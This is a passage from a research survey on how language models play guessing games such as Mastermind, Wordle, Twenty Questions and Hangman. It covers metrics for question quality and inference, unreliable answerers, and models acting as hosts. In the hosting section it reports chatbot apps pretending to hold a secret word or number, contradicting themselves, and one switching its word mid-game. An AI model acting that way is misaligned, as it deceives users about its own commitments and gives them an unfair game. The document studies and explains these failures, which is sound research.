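Some researchers extend the horizon by having a model play several games in a row while the earlier ones stay in its context. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* does this with its training method, ORBIT. Its version of Mastermind has 120 possible codes and allows three guesses per game. The code stays the same for three games, so the model gets up to nine guesses at it.

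Three guesses are too few even for perfect play. After the first guess, the eight replies that leave the game open correspond to groups of 36, 27, 18, 18, 9, 6, 3 and 2 codes. There are nine possible replies to the second guess, so the last two guesses can win for at most nine codes in any group. Including the first guess itself, that makes at most

1 + 5 × 9 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 57

of the 120 codes. A perfect player therefore loses more than half of its first games.

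Going through the cases shows that five guesses are always enough to find the code, so a perfect player can win by the second game at the latest and name the code on the first guess of the third. The third game tests whether the model has used the replies from the first two, or at least remembers the code if it has already found it.

ORBIT trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and Hangman, and rewarded it for the number of wins across three attempts at the same task. A comparison version was rewarded for each game separately. On the third attempt at Mastermind, which neither version had trained on, the ORBIT version won 59% of the time, the comparison version 21% and the untrained model 27%.

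The difference makes sense because a model rewarded one game at a time gains nothing by using a guess to get information that will only help in the next game. A model trained with ORBIT can benefit from such a guess, just as a Wordle player with three turns left can benefit from playing FILMS. A 14B model trained with ORBIT matched GPT-5.2 on average across Mastermind and a maze game, but 59% is far below the 100% that perfect play would achieve in the third game.

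*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* uses the same three-game format and adds a memory that carries over to new codes. One model plays practice games, and another reads them and writes short pieces of advice, including mistakes to avoid. The researchers then freeze this advice and give it to the player for games with unseen codes. The table gives the share of codes the player found in at least one of the three games.

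| Guesser | No memory of practice | Records of practice games | Written advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 68% | 65% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 49% | 64% |

Old replies in memory are clues only if the code stays the same from one game to the next. When the code changes, only the lessons about how to play carry over, which may be why a few sentences of advice helped more than the records themselves.

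The player gets nine guesses and needs at most five, so by this measure the format has a slack of at least four. The 68% for gpt-oss-120b is therefore a weak result, even though its individual games were too short to win reliably.

### Is this long-horizon decision-making?

Auzina and colleagues call Twenty Questions a "classic long-horizon" task, and other papers describe these games similarly. The description has some merit, because the guesser learns only at the end whether it has won, and the value of an early question depends on what it makes possible later. For researchers who train small models, twenty turns is already a long stretch over which to assign credit from a single reward at the end.

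The games need little planning, though. In Wordle, the greedy rule looks only one turn ahead and comes within 2% of the best average. Some positions, such as the one with eight words, require looking further ahead, but two or three turns are enough. A task that a player can solve almost perfectly by looking one turn ahead is a weak test of long-term planning.

The hidden answer also never changes during a game, and Zou and colleagues keep it fixed in their mathematical model. The guesser's actions change only what it knows and how many turns it has left, so a reply from turn 1 is still true on turn 20. An agent that repairs a large program, in contrast, changes the program itself. A test that passed earlier may fail after an edit, so the agent has to notice which of its findings are out of date.

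The only irreversible effect of a step in these games is that it uses up a turn. A silly question uses one turn, just as a good one does, and leaves every later question available. An agent that deletes the wrong file or sends an email too early may not be able to undo the mistake, so it has to judge in advance which steps need extra care. Some other games used with ORBIT are closer to this. In Minesweeper, revealing a mine ends the game, and in the maze each move changes which moves are possible next.

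If a model makes a serious mistake on 1% of its steps, independently each time, it has a 78% chance of completing 25 steps without a serious mistake, but only a 5% chance of completing 300. This comparison is rough because real agents can repair some of their mistakes. Still, a 1% error rate would hardly show in a guessing game with a few spare turns, because one wasted guess seldom loses the game. The same error rate could be the main cause of failure in a task of several hundred steps.

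A task can also be hard for reasons other than the number of steps. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* includes physics puzzles in which the player places a ball so that it sets off the right chain of collisions. Without practice or advice, GPT-6 Astra solved 6% of one of the two hardest types and none of the other. These are hard because a tiny change in the ball's starting position can send it somewhere completely different.

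Testers can lengthen guessing games by using longer codes, but this adds none of the missing features. A Mastermind code with a hundred pegs would take many more guesses, but the secret would still be fixed throughout.

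## Telling good questions from good inference

To win one of these games, a guesser has to ask useful questions, work out what the replies imply, and decide when it has enough information to answer. A win rate measures only the result, so guessers with different weaknesses can get the same score.

Take the eight animals again (dog, horse, whale, bat, eagle, penguin, salmon, frog), all equally likely. The guesser may ask up to three yes-or-no questions and then gets one guess, which ends the game. A perfect player halves the list each time, for example with "Is it a mammal?", "Is it a bird?" and "Can it fly?", and always wins. Now suppose that three other players have one weakness each:

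- Ann asks poor questions. She tries "Is it the dog?", "Is it the horse?" and "Is it the whale?", stops if she hears a yes, and otherwise picks one of the five animals left.
- Ben asks the perfect player's questions but forgets the third reply, so he picks at random from the two animals that the first two replies left.
- Cara asks the perfect player's first two questions and then guesses, with two animals left and one question unused.

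All three win half their games. Ann wins whenever the answer is one of the three animals she asks about, and one time in five when it isn't. Ben and Cara each choose between two animals.

### Five measures

To tell these players apart, a tester has to track the consistent set, which Cunanan and Thielscher call the candidate set. Let *C* be that set before a question *q*, and *C*_r the part of it that would produce the reply *r*. If the candidates are equally likely, the expected information gain is

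EIG(*q*) = log₂ |*C*| − Σ (|*C*_r| / |*C*|) × log₂ |*C*_r|.

*Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024), which uses this measure to train a model, credits cognitive science with both the measure and the use of Twenty Questions as a test bed. A fair evaluation compares each move with the best one available at that point, since a low value isn't always a fault. With two candidates left, no question can be worth more than one bit, and on the last turn the guesser should name a candidate.

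The next measure concerns inference. It is the share of guesses, not counting the first, that fit all the earlier replies:

fit = (later guesses that belong to *C*) / (all later guesses).

Here too, a low value may not be a mistake, because a player can give up the chance of being right on that turn to learn more, as when guessing FILMS in the _IGHT position. A tester can allow for this by checking whether a guess outside *C* gave more information than any guess inside it would have.

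The prompt also affects the share of guesses that fit the clues. Stav and colleagues gave their Wordle players "strategy tips" to keep green letters in place, reuse yellow ones and avoid grey ones. A model that follows these tips will have a high share of fitting guesses and will never play FILMS, so the share partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

A question is useless if its expected information gain is zero. The clearest example is a repeated question, but repeating a question can be a sensible check if the answerer sometimes makes mistakes.

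Final sufficiency is the share of games in which the replies have left exactly one candidate by the time the guesser answers. A low value is not a fault when wrong guesses carry little penalty, as in Wordle, where a player with two possible words left should just guess one of them.

The last measure is the share of games won among those in which the replies left one candidate. Golde and colleagues isolated it in Mastermind by letting Knuth's algorithm choose the guesses. A low value is harder to interpret when the guesser has no list of candidates, because it may not detect that only one is left.

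| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected gain per question | 0.59 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Final guess fits every reply | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Final sufficiency | 38% | 100% | 0% |
| Success with one candidate left | 100% | 50% | never arises |

### A Mastermind game, measured

The *Skill-Pro* game with the code 3516 shows how much a win rate can hide. At the start, 360 codes are possible.

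| Guess | Reply | Fits earlier replies | Codes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 2 white | – | 84 |
| 5612 | 1 black, 2 white | yes | 22 |
| 3624 | 1 black, 1 white | no | 2 |
| 1356 | 1 black, 3 white | no | 1 |

The model narrowed 360 codes to one after four guesses, but it was lucky. Its third guess, 3624, contradicted both earlier replies, so it couldn't win. It also had an expected gain of 2.4 bits, while 4625, which fit both replies, offered 3.1 bits and a chance of winning. The reply to 3624 happened to leave only two of the 22 remaining codes, a gain of 3.5 bits.

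Those two codes were 3516 and 4651. Guessing either one would have shown which was correct, with a 50% chance of winning on that guess. The model instead guessed 1356, which also showed which was correct but couldn't win. Neither of its next two guesses was 3516, the only code left, so only one of its five later guesses fitted the replies. It had also tried to repeat 1234 immediately, which the program rejected.

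This log can't show whether the model misread the pegs or read them correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. In 2023, Chalamalasetti and colleagues tried to separate these steps by having models explain each Wordle guess. They checked whether the explanation described the colours correctly, whether its conclusion followed, and whether the guess was consistent with that conclusion. GPT-3.5 got the colours wrong in 52% of 50 explanations, so most of its trouble began with reading the feedback, before any use of strategy.

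### Knowing when to answer

In most guessing games a wrong guess costs only a turn, which makes it hard to see whether a model knows when it knows enough. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, used a card game called Eleusis in which the timing matters more. The player has to discover a hidden rule, such as "colours must alternate". On each turn the model plays a card, learns whether the rule allows it, and may guess the rule. The score is

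(31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong guesses.

The model also writes down its best current rule and its confidence in it on every turn, even when it doesn't guess, so Louapre could measure how long a model held the right rule before guessing it. GPT-5.2 was too cautious, waiting 3.5 turns on average and making only 0.28 wrong guesses per round. Most of the 12 models were too quick to guess. They guessed within about a turn of finding the rule but made more than 0.5 wrong guesses per round.

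Guessing now instead of a turn later saves one point if the rule is right and loses two if it's wrong, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. All the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time, and guessing at that point loses 1.4 points on average. Louapre also rescored the same games as if the models had guessed every rule they wrote down, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Claude Opus 4.5, the best player, rose from 17.0 to 20.5 points per round, so poor timing had lost it 3.5 points per round.

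### MT-InfoSeek: how much is missing?

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates how well a model asks questions from how well it draws inferences, in subjects well beyond guessing games. Its test suite, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in which the model lacks some of the facts and has to ask for them.

Formally, a problem has variables, rules that connect them, some values already given, and a target whose value the model must find. The target is known if every way of filling in the missing values that obeys the rules gives the target the same value. A set of variables is sufficient if learning their values would make the target known, whatever those values are. The amount of missing information, *k*, is the size of the smallest sufficient set.

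In one of their examples, an animal that can swim must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can ask whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. Only all three answers together are guaranteed to identify the animal, so *k* is 3, even though identifying one of four animals takes only 2 bits of information. *k* describes the worst case, and a lucky player may need fewer questions. For example, a yes to gills identifies the shark immediately. Huang and colleagues say that the penguin takes all three questions, but by their definition a yes to feathers is enough.

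The problems come from five areas:

- In the logic problems, the model knows rules about a person called Alice, for example that if she is plain and proud then she is smart. It asks about her traits until it can say whether she has some other trait.
- The mathematics problems are school-level calculations with up to four quantities missing, plus a harder set that a program generated.
- In biology, genes switch one another on and off. The model asks which are active at the start and predicts where the network will settle.
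- The medical problems follow 59 diagnostic procedures from textbooks and guidelines.
- The fifth area is Twenty Questions. The guesser writes its own questions, so there is no fixed set of variables and *k* has no value.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and open models from the Qwen and gpt-oss families. They ran each problem with different hidden answers, so that a model couldn't do well by always giving the most likely one.

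Before asking any questions, the models had to say how many facts were missing from each logic problem. They said that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of problems, but they often got the number wrong. GPT-5 was right 94% of the time when one fact was missing, 50% with two and 26% with three. With two missing, where the options ran from zero to four, the models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

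Choosing the facts was even harder. When the models had to name a smallest sufficient set of facts without knowing its size, none succeeded more than 40% of the time with two facts missing or 20% with three. Telling them the size helped only a little.

### Enough information and right answers

When the models could ask one question at a time, Huang and colleagues recorded final sufficiency separately from the answer. These are results for logic problems with three missing facts:

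| Model | Had enough information | Answered correctly | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 93.5% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0% | 69.8% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 |

The answer is always yes or no, so a model that stops too early is still right about half the time. If Gemini 3 Flash had answered perfectly whenever it had enough information and guessed at random otherwise, it would have scored 70%, close to its actual 67.5%. The same calculation gives 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 64% for Qwen3-30B. Lucky guesses would produce nearly all the gap between the two columns.

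Some of the weaker results came from models stopping too soon. In a further test, the program rejected any answer given before the third question but let the model choose its questions. Qwen3-30B then had enough information in 53% of games, up from 27.5%, while GPT-5-mini's rate hardly changed. In 82% of games, GPT-5 kept asking questions after the replies had settled the answer. The test did not penalize extra questions, so GPT-5 often had enough information partly because it used a strategy that would waste guesses in Wordle.

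Stopping early isn't a fixed trait of a model, either. In the gene problems with four missing values, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped with enough information in about 91% of cases, compared with 63% for GPT-5 in one version of the task and 52% in the other.

In some tasks, by contrast, models are worse at inference than at asking questions. When four quantities were missing from the simpler mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120B had enough information 60% of the time but gave the right answer only 32% of the time, so it got at least 28% of these problems wrong despite having the information it needed.

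The medical problems also raise the question of order, because an early finding determines which test makes sense next. With three findings missing, GPT-5-mini was right 82% of the time when it collected all three in the order of the textbook procedure, and 62% when it collected all three in a different order. The order may not cause the difference, because a model that already knows the procedure is more likely both to follow it and to reach the right conclusion. In Mastermind, by contrast, a given set of guesses and replies leaves the same possible codes in any order.

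### Similar questions, different results

In Twenty Questions, Huang and colleagues divided each question's expected information gain by the current entropy to get the share of the remaining uncertainty that the question was expected to remove. The table covers 200 hidden objects, with 20 turns for each and GPT-5-mini answering the questions.

| Guesser | Uncertainty removed per question | Objects found |
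|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.3% | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16.4% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 15.6% | 13.5% |

Models that asked better questions generally won more games, but gpt-oss-20B found 22 objects and Qwen3-30B found 53, even though their questions were almost equally informative. That difference is too large to be due to chance.

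Some of it may not come from inference. Dividing by the remaining entropy favours late turns, although it is meant to make early and late turns comparable. In the game with eight animals, three perfect questions would score 33%, 50% and 100%. Two guessers can therefore have the same average with a different mix of good and bad turns.

A second experiment gives cleaner evidence. Huang and colleagues took finished dialogues, removed the original guesser's answer, and asked several models to name the object. Given the same questions and replies, the stronger models identified the object more often. Some games therefore fail even though the dialogue contains enough clues for a stronger model to identify the object. But the stronger models may also know more about the objects, or have a better sense of which ones a tester is likely to choose, and this test can't separate such knowledge from deduction.

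The researchers also tracked the entropy after every turn. It fell quickly while the guessers asked about broad categories, then levelled off. Halving the candidates with each question would lower entropy in a straight line and narrow 405 candidates to one in nine questions, so a curve that flattens while multiple candidates and turns remain indicates a problem. Late questions more often had no clear yes-or-no answer for the remaining objects, such as questions about what an object is mostly made of.

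Two games played by Qwen3-4B show how this happens. In one, the replies had pointed to some kind of bear, but the model went back to animals that the replies had ruled out and ended with a wrong guess. In the other, it kept asking about materials and chemistry when it needed to ask what the object was for.

### Stand-in lists, luck and written reasoning

These figures for Twenty Questions depend on a list of candidates that the game doesn't supply. Huang and colleagues used a stand-in list of 188 objects, but there were 200 hidden objects, so at least 12 were missing from it. In games with those objects, the entropy could fall almost to zero even though the true answer wasn't on the list.

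They also needed to know how each candidate would have answered each question, so they used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to label each candidate with its expected answer. They then multiplied a candidate's probability by 0.98 if its label matched the actual reply, by 0.5 if the label was "pass" (no clear yes or no), and by 0.02 otherwise. One wrong label can therefore cut the true answer's odds against a rival by a factor of 49, which takes 5.6 bits of further evidence to offset.

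To check the calculated gain, a human judge looked at 200 pairs of questions and chose the question in each pair that would narrow the list more. The judge agreed with the calculation 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The calculated gain is therefore better suited to comparing averages over many games than to judging a single question.

The measured benefit of informative questions depends on how information gain is estimated. Hutson and colleagues estimated it both from a model's scores for concepts and from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Games whose average gain was one standard deviation higher had an expected length 43% shorter by the first measure and 19% shorter by the second.

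Even with a perfect list, a tester has to choose between the expected gain and the realised gain, which is the actual fall in entropy after the reply. Pedrozo and colleagues used the realised gain. Luck averages out over many games with randomly drawn answers, but in a single game a poor guess can have a high realised gain, as 3624 would in the Mastermind game.

Some researchers try to explain a model's move by studying the reasoning it writes beforehand. In the logic problems, Huang and colleagues counted which facts a model considered asking for on its first turn. The model was more likely to end up with enough information when a larger share of those facts belonged to the smallest sufficient set. General remarks that more information was needed did not predict this outcome. The written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but a model may not choose its move the way its reasoning describes.

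*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a gap between models' statements and the information in their internal activity. The researchers trained simple statistical readouts, called probes, to predict hidden facts about a game from that activity. The probes were more accurate than the model's own statements in four of five tests. The exception was the test involving a secret word, which was the most like a guessing game, but the researchers had to use a cruder probe there. They calculated that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved the models' results in about 95% of games. A model may therefore make a bad move because it fails to use a correct inference when choosing what to do.

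In one of the three games, however, the prompt asked only for the letter of the move, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length first. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studied such reasoning in games where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The researchers split the text into sentences and asked the model at each point what it believed and what it would do. Changes in belief tended to come before changes in the planned action, which suggests that the reasoning helps determine the move. For Wordle and Mastermind, a tester can avoid the problem because a program can calculate the expected gain and the share of fitting guesses from the moves and replies alone.

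## Who holds the secret: unreliable replies and models as hosts

The programs that answer in Wordle and Mastermind are always right unless they have a bug, but the language models that usually answer in Twenty Questions can make mistakes. In MT-InfoSeek, Huang and colleagues give the answerer a prompt that names the hidden object and allows five replies: yes, no, partially, not applicable, and a set sentence that confirms a correct guess. The prompt forbids explanations, so the answerer shouldn't add hints, but its replies can still be wrong.

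### How a wrong reply spoils a game

Suppose the hidden animal is the bat from the list of eight, and the answerer wrongly says that it isn't a mammal. A guesser that trusts this reply keeps only the eagle, penguin, salmon and frog. It asks whether the animal is a bird and hears no, asks whether it has legs and hears yes, and names the frog. The guesser reasoned correctly, and it couldn't have detected the mistake from the later replies, which were all true.

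Even rare errors add up over a long game. If each reply has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 20 replies is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

A guesser that rules out every answer that conflicts with a reply would therefore rule out the true one in a third of its full-length games, however good its questions were.

A guesser that allows for errors can lose much less. A yes-or-no reply that is wrong 2% of the time still carries up to 0.86 bits, so twenty of them carry up to 17.2 bits instead of 20. The guesser has to treat conflicting answers as unlikely instead of impossible, and use some questions as checks. Repeating a question is a poor check, because an answerer that has a fact wrong will probably get it wrong again. In the bat game, "Does it lay eggs?" would be a better check on the reply about mammals.

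A true reply can also mislead. Hutson and colleagues describe an object that a person can only just hold. If the guesser asks whether you can hold it in your hands, "yes" is correct, but the guesser may then look for something much smaller. They also found errors in which the answerer misunderstood the question or didn't know enough about the object, and they see no simple remedy for those.

### Checking the answerer

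As one of several checks on their answerers, Huang and colleagues put each question to the same model three times. All three replies agreed for 92% to 96% of questions, which shows that the answerers are consistent, though they could still repeat the same wrong answer.

They also put 545 questions to three models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 each agreed with Qwen3-30B Instruct on about 94% of them or slightly fewer. Most disagreements were about whether a question had a clear answer. For example, Qwen answered yes when asked whether Mount Rushmore is man-made, while the other two models and a human judge treated the question as having no clear yes-or-no answer.

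Agreement between models doesn't guarantee a good reply either. Qwen and GPT-5-mini both replied no when asked whether T-Rex is a living thing, while GPT-5.4 and the human judge chose yes. "No" is defensible because the species is extinct, but it is likely to lead a guesser to rule out every animal.

For a broader comparison with human judgement, one person labelled 300 questions without seeing the models' replies. The labels matched Qwen's replies 92% of the time, GPT-5-mini's 95% and GPT-5.4's 96%. If 5% of replies differ from a human's, and the differences are independent, about 64% of 20-reply games contain at least one such reply. Most of these differences are borderline cases, but borderline cases can still matter, as with T-Rex.

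To find out how many losses came from outright errors, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol label the questions from 111 games. They counted only the 1,669 turns on which both models gave the same definite yes or no. GPT-5-mini's replies matched theirs on 99.9% of these turns. The check found no errors in 110 of the games, yet the guesser lost 72% of those 110. Outright errors therefore explain hardly any of the losses. The check leaves out questions without a clear answer, so it can't show how often those misled the guesser.

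In the medical problems, the answerer instead matches the guesser's question to one on a prepared list and returns the stored answer. In a check of 200 replies, 7% were clear mismatches. In one, the guesser asked what type of hair loss a patient had, and the answerer matched this to a question about how long it had lasted. The mismatch rate was 9% for questions from Qwen3-30B and 5% for those from GPT-5. With so few replies, the gap could be due to chance, but a guesser that words its questions more clearly may well get more reliable replies.

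### The same guessers with another answerer

Huang and colleagues ran their Twenty Questions games twice, once with GPT-5-mini as the answerer and once with Qwen3-30B Instruct. The games used two lists, a mixed one of 111 animals, places, foods and objects and another of 200 objects. The table gives win rates.

| Guesser | Mixed list, GPT-5-mini answers | Mixed list, Qwen answers | Objects, GPT-5-mini answers | Objects, Qwen answers |
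|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.1% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.7% | 45.9% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.3% | 39.6% | 38.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 27.9% | 27.0% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 22.5% | 20.7% | 13.5% | 21.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17.1% | 20.7% | 11.0% | 14.5% |

On the mixed list, GPT-5 won 60 games with one answerer and 44 with the other. Gemini 3 Flash won 53 and 51, so the choice of answerer decided which model won more games. GPT-5's gap of 16 games is about twice the standard error, but it is the largest of twelve gaps in the table, so chance may have contributed.

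GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did worse on both lists when Qwen answered than when GPT-5-mini did. They may interpret borderline questions the same way GPT-5-mini does when it answers. But gpt-oss-20B, which also comes from OpenAI, did better on both lists with Qwen, so a shared developer can't be the whole explanation. Alternatively, strong guessers may rely more on each reply, so odd replies hurt them more. On the mixed list, Qwen's replies matched the human labels 91% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-5-mini's.

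GPT-5's drop did not show up in the measured uncertainty. On the mixed list, the average entropy at the end of its games was 1.37 when GPT-5-mini answered and 1.10 when Qwen did, so the candidates seemed better narrowed down with Qwen, even though GPT-5 won less often. Qwen had also supplied the expected answers used to calculate the entropy. When it misjudged a fact during a game, it probably made the same mistake in those answers, and the entropy fell as if the reply had been correct.

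A similar swap in *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), a version of the game about the physical properties of objects, made less difference. Over 1,009 games per guesser, replacing Qwen3-14B with GPT-5 as the answerer changed success rates by at most 2.6 points. Several guessers changed places in the paper's figures, although the paper reports that the ranking stayed the same. In the basic game, Qwen3.5-9B beat GPT-5-mini by 25.1% to 22.8% when Qwen3-14B answered, but lost by 24.4% to 23.3% when GPT-5 answered. When the researchers added a set of rules called KARI, the same swap moved GPT-5 from fourth to first among the five guessers listed.

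The answerer in that game has a written list of the object's properties, which probably leaves less room for interpretation. Errors still occur when the list doesn't settle a question. Qwen3-14B made most of its mistakes when it had to compare the object's size with something outside the list, such as a shoebox.

### A host with nowhere to keep its secret

In all these games, the tester chose the hidden answer and gave it to the answerer. A person playing with a chatbot may instead ask the model to be the host, which both picks the secret and responds to the player's questions or guesses.

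| Role of the model | Where the secret is | What the game tests |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser | With the other player | Choosing questions, drawing conclusions, knowing when to answer |
| Answerer with a given secret | In the model's prompt | Knowledge of the secret and interpretation of questions |
| Host | Wherever the model can store it | Keeping to one secret without revealing it, and answering correctly for it |

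In an ordinary chat, only the text carries over from one turn to the next, so the model loses any choice it didn't write down. Servers often keep intermediate calculations from earlier turns to save time, but Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that these depend only on the text and the model's fixed weights. They therefore contain no record of an unwritten choice.

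Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot asked to think of an object for Twenty Questions never commits to one. It produces each answer on the spot to fit the earlier answers, and every object that still fits remains possible. They meant this as an analogy for the characters that chatbots play, and did not suggest that the model stores a list of the possible objects.

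Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose a Hangman host has revealed the pattern \_A\_E, CAKE and GAME both still fit, and the guesser proposes K.

1. If the secret is CAKE, the host must show the K in third place. If it is GAME, the host must say that there is no K.
2. The host sees only the public conversation, which is the same in both cases.
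3. Its reply, or the probabilities with which it draws a reply, must therefore also be the same in both cases.
4. So it can't be sure of answering correctly for whichever word is the secret.

The host could avoid this by writing the word in the chat, but then the guesser would see it. Choosing replies at random doesn't help either, because the host must always give one reply in the first case and a different reply in the second.

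The argument assumes that the secret could have been either word. It would not apply to a host that used CAKE in every game, because the model's weights would then supply the word on every turn. Nor would it apply to a host that derived its word from the opening message by a fixed rule. But a guesser could learn such a word by playing again, so neither method keeps the secret well.

A model can keep its secret in hidden reasoning, but only if it writes the secret there and the reasoning is kept from one turn to the next. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe the documentation as of November 2026. OpenAI's guidance describes conversations that discard the reasoning after each turn, though developers can send it back or opt in to keeping it. Anthropic's interface removes earlier reasoning with older Claude models and keeps it by default with newer ones.

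### The Hangman test

To test whether a host holds one particular secret word, Baldelli and colleagues stop the game after four turns (the opening message with the rules and three guesses) and make several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they ask the host to reveal its word. In each of the others, they ask whether the secret is a particular word. They try five words that fit the game so far, including the revealed one. The host passes if it confirms the word it revealed and rejects the other four, provided it did not give the word away earlier.

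Each figure in the table is the share of 50 games that the host passed.

| What the host can see | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public chat | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| The chat and all its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| The chat and a private note, rewritten when the model chooses | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| The chat and a private note, rewritten at a fixed step | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

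The models did about as well as chance when they had only the public chat. A host that said yes to each word with probability one in five would pass 8% of the time.

Four existing memory systems for chatbots did no better, with pass rates from 0% to 14%. They save facts from the conversation, such as the user wanting to guess the letter H, but the secret word had never appeared there. The private notes recorded the word itself, such as "planet" or "puzzle". The notes were usually under 100 tokens long, whereas keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much text.

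A place to store the secret isn't always enough. In a second task, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student can practise diagnosis. Qwen3-32B passed at most 20% of these games, whichever kind of private note it had, and it often revealed the illness.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps in November 2025. All three pretended to have a word until challenged, then admitted that they had none. Gemini's reasoning summary shows it choosing GALAXY on the first turn, then telling the user that there was no A because the word was JUNGLE.

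### Consistent replies without a secret

A host can avoid contradicting itself even if it has no secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag studied this in Bulls and Cows with five different digits and no leading zero, which allows 27,216 possible secrets. In their simulations, the guesser always picked a random number that fitted all the replies so far.

The first simulated host ignored the history and gave each guess a reply that would be plausible on its own. After two turns, no secret number fitted all the replies in 12% of its games. This rose to 52% after four turns, 79% after five and 100% after seven. With an honest host, the typical number of possible secrets falls from 3,864 after one guess to 542 after two, about 54 after three, 5 after four and 1 by the fifth. By then, nearly any reply that ignores the history rules out every remaining secret.

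A host that took the history into account on 95% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games. The average game lasts about six turns, so roughly a quarter of games would include at least one reply that ignores the history. In about half of those games, the reply happens to be consistent with the earlier ones anyway.

The host can avoid contradictions by picking, for each guess, a random number that fits all its earlier replies, answering as if that number were the secret, and then discarding it. Kocakir and Ugurdag show that no guesser can distinguish this host from an honest one by how the games turn out. If an honest host drew its number at random, all the numbers that still fit are equally likely, so the chance of each reply is the share of those numbers that would produce it. The host that discards its numbers gives each reply with the same chance. The simulated guesser averaged 5.92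 guesses against either host.

An uncommitted host can also cheat without contradicting itself. If it always gives the reply that leaves the most candidate numbers, the average rises 41%, to 8.37 guesses. Huang and colleagues deliberately used a similar answerer for some of their logic and gene problems. The final answer is fixed, but the program chooses the other facts during the game to delay the guesser. Their main finding on the gene problems still held with a cooperative or random answerer: as the number of missing facts rose from one to four, the share of games in which models gathered enough information fell by 25 to 42 points.

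A test that only checks for contradictions can't show whether the host had a secret. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) have the model act as host, choosing a noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answering up to 20 yes-or-no questions about it. The model loses only if an answer contradicts an earlier one, so it could get a perfect score without ever choosing a noun. Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded in 95.5% of games and the much cheaper Flash-Lite in 82.5%.

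Staying consistent is also easier in Twenty Questions than in Bulls and Cows. If a question separates the remaining nouns, the host can answer either yes or no without contradicting earlier replies. In Bulls and Cows, if three numbers are left, at most three of the 20 or so possible replies avoid a contradiction.

### Five voice games and a repair

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice. A web page read the guesses aloud and, after every reply, calculated which numbers were still possible. It always guessed one of these, so ChatGPT could have answered "you win" to any guess and been consistent with its earlier replies.

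ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number in all five games, but it contradicted itself in every game, with the first contradiction coming between turns 4 and 7. In one game, its first six replies left 73685 as the only possible number. The page guessed 73685, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. In another game, it gave the same reply five times in a row. When asked for its number at the end, it named one in four of the games, and each contradicted at least four of its replies. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten.

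These results best match a simulated host that takes the history into account on about 30% of turns. Five games leave a wide margin of error, but a rate of 80% or more is unlikely. The games can't show how much of the trouble came from having no secret and how much from comparing digits badly, since a host that had chosen a number could also miscount.

Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a repair that takes both jobs away from the model:

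1. A server draws the number and a long random string, and stores both where the model can't read them.
2. It publishes a hash of the two, a short code that anyone can compute from them but that doesn't reveal them.
3. A program scores each guess, and the model only reads out the result.
4. At the end, the server reveals the number and the string. The user computes the hash again and checks that it matches the published one.

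The random string is necessary because a user could otherwise compute the hash of each of the 27,216 numbers and find the secret. The matching hash proves that the host didn't change the number during the game, and once the user knows the number, they can also check the replies. The proposal still needs a trial with a real assistant. It would give users a fair game, but a tester couldn't use it to measure how well a model hosts, because the server keeps the secret and the program works out the replies.

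## Shortcuts: memory, code and leaked answers

Even when every reply is correct, a guesser can win without asking good questions or drawing the right conclusions. It may have seen the answers in training, pass the work to a program, share a convention with the answerer, or find the answer in a file.

### What a model may already know

Contamination means that material from a test appears in a model's training data. *WinoWhat* (2025), which rewords a well-known common-sense test, describes degrees of contamination, from information about the task to the test items with their answers. Contamination in guessing games has a similar range.

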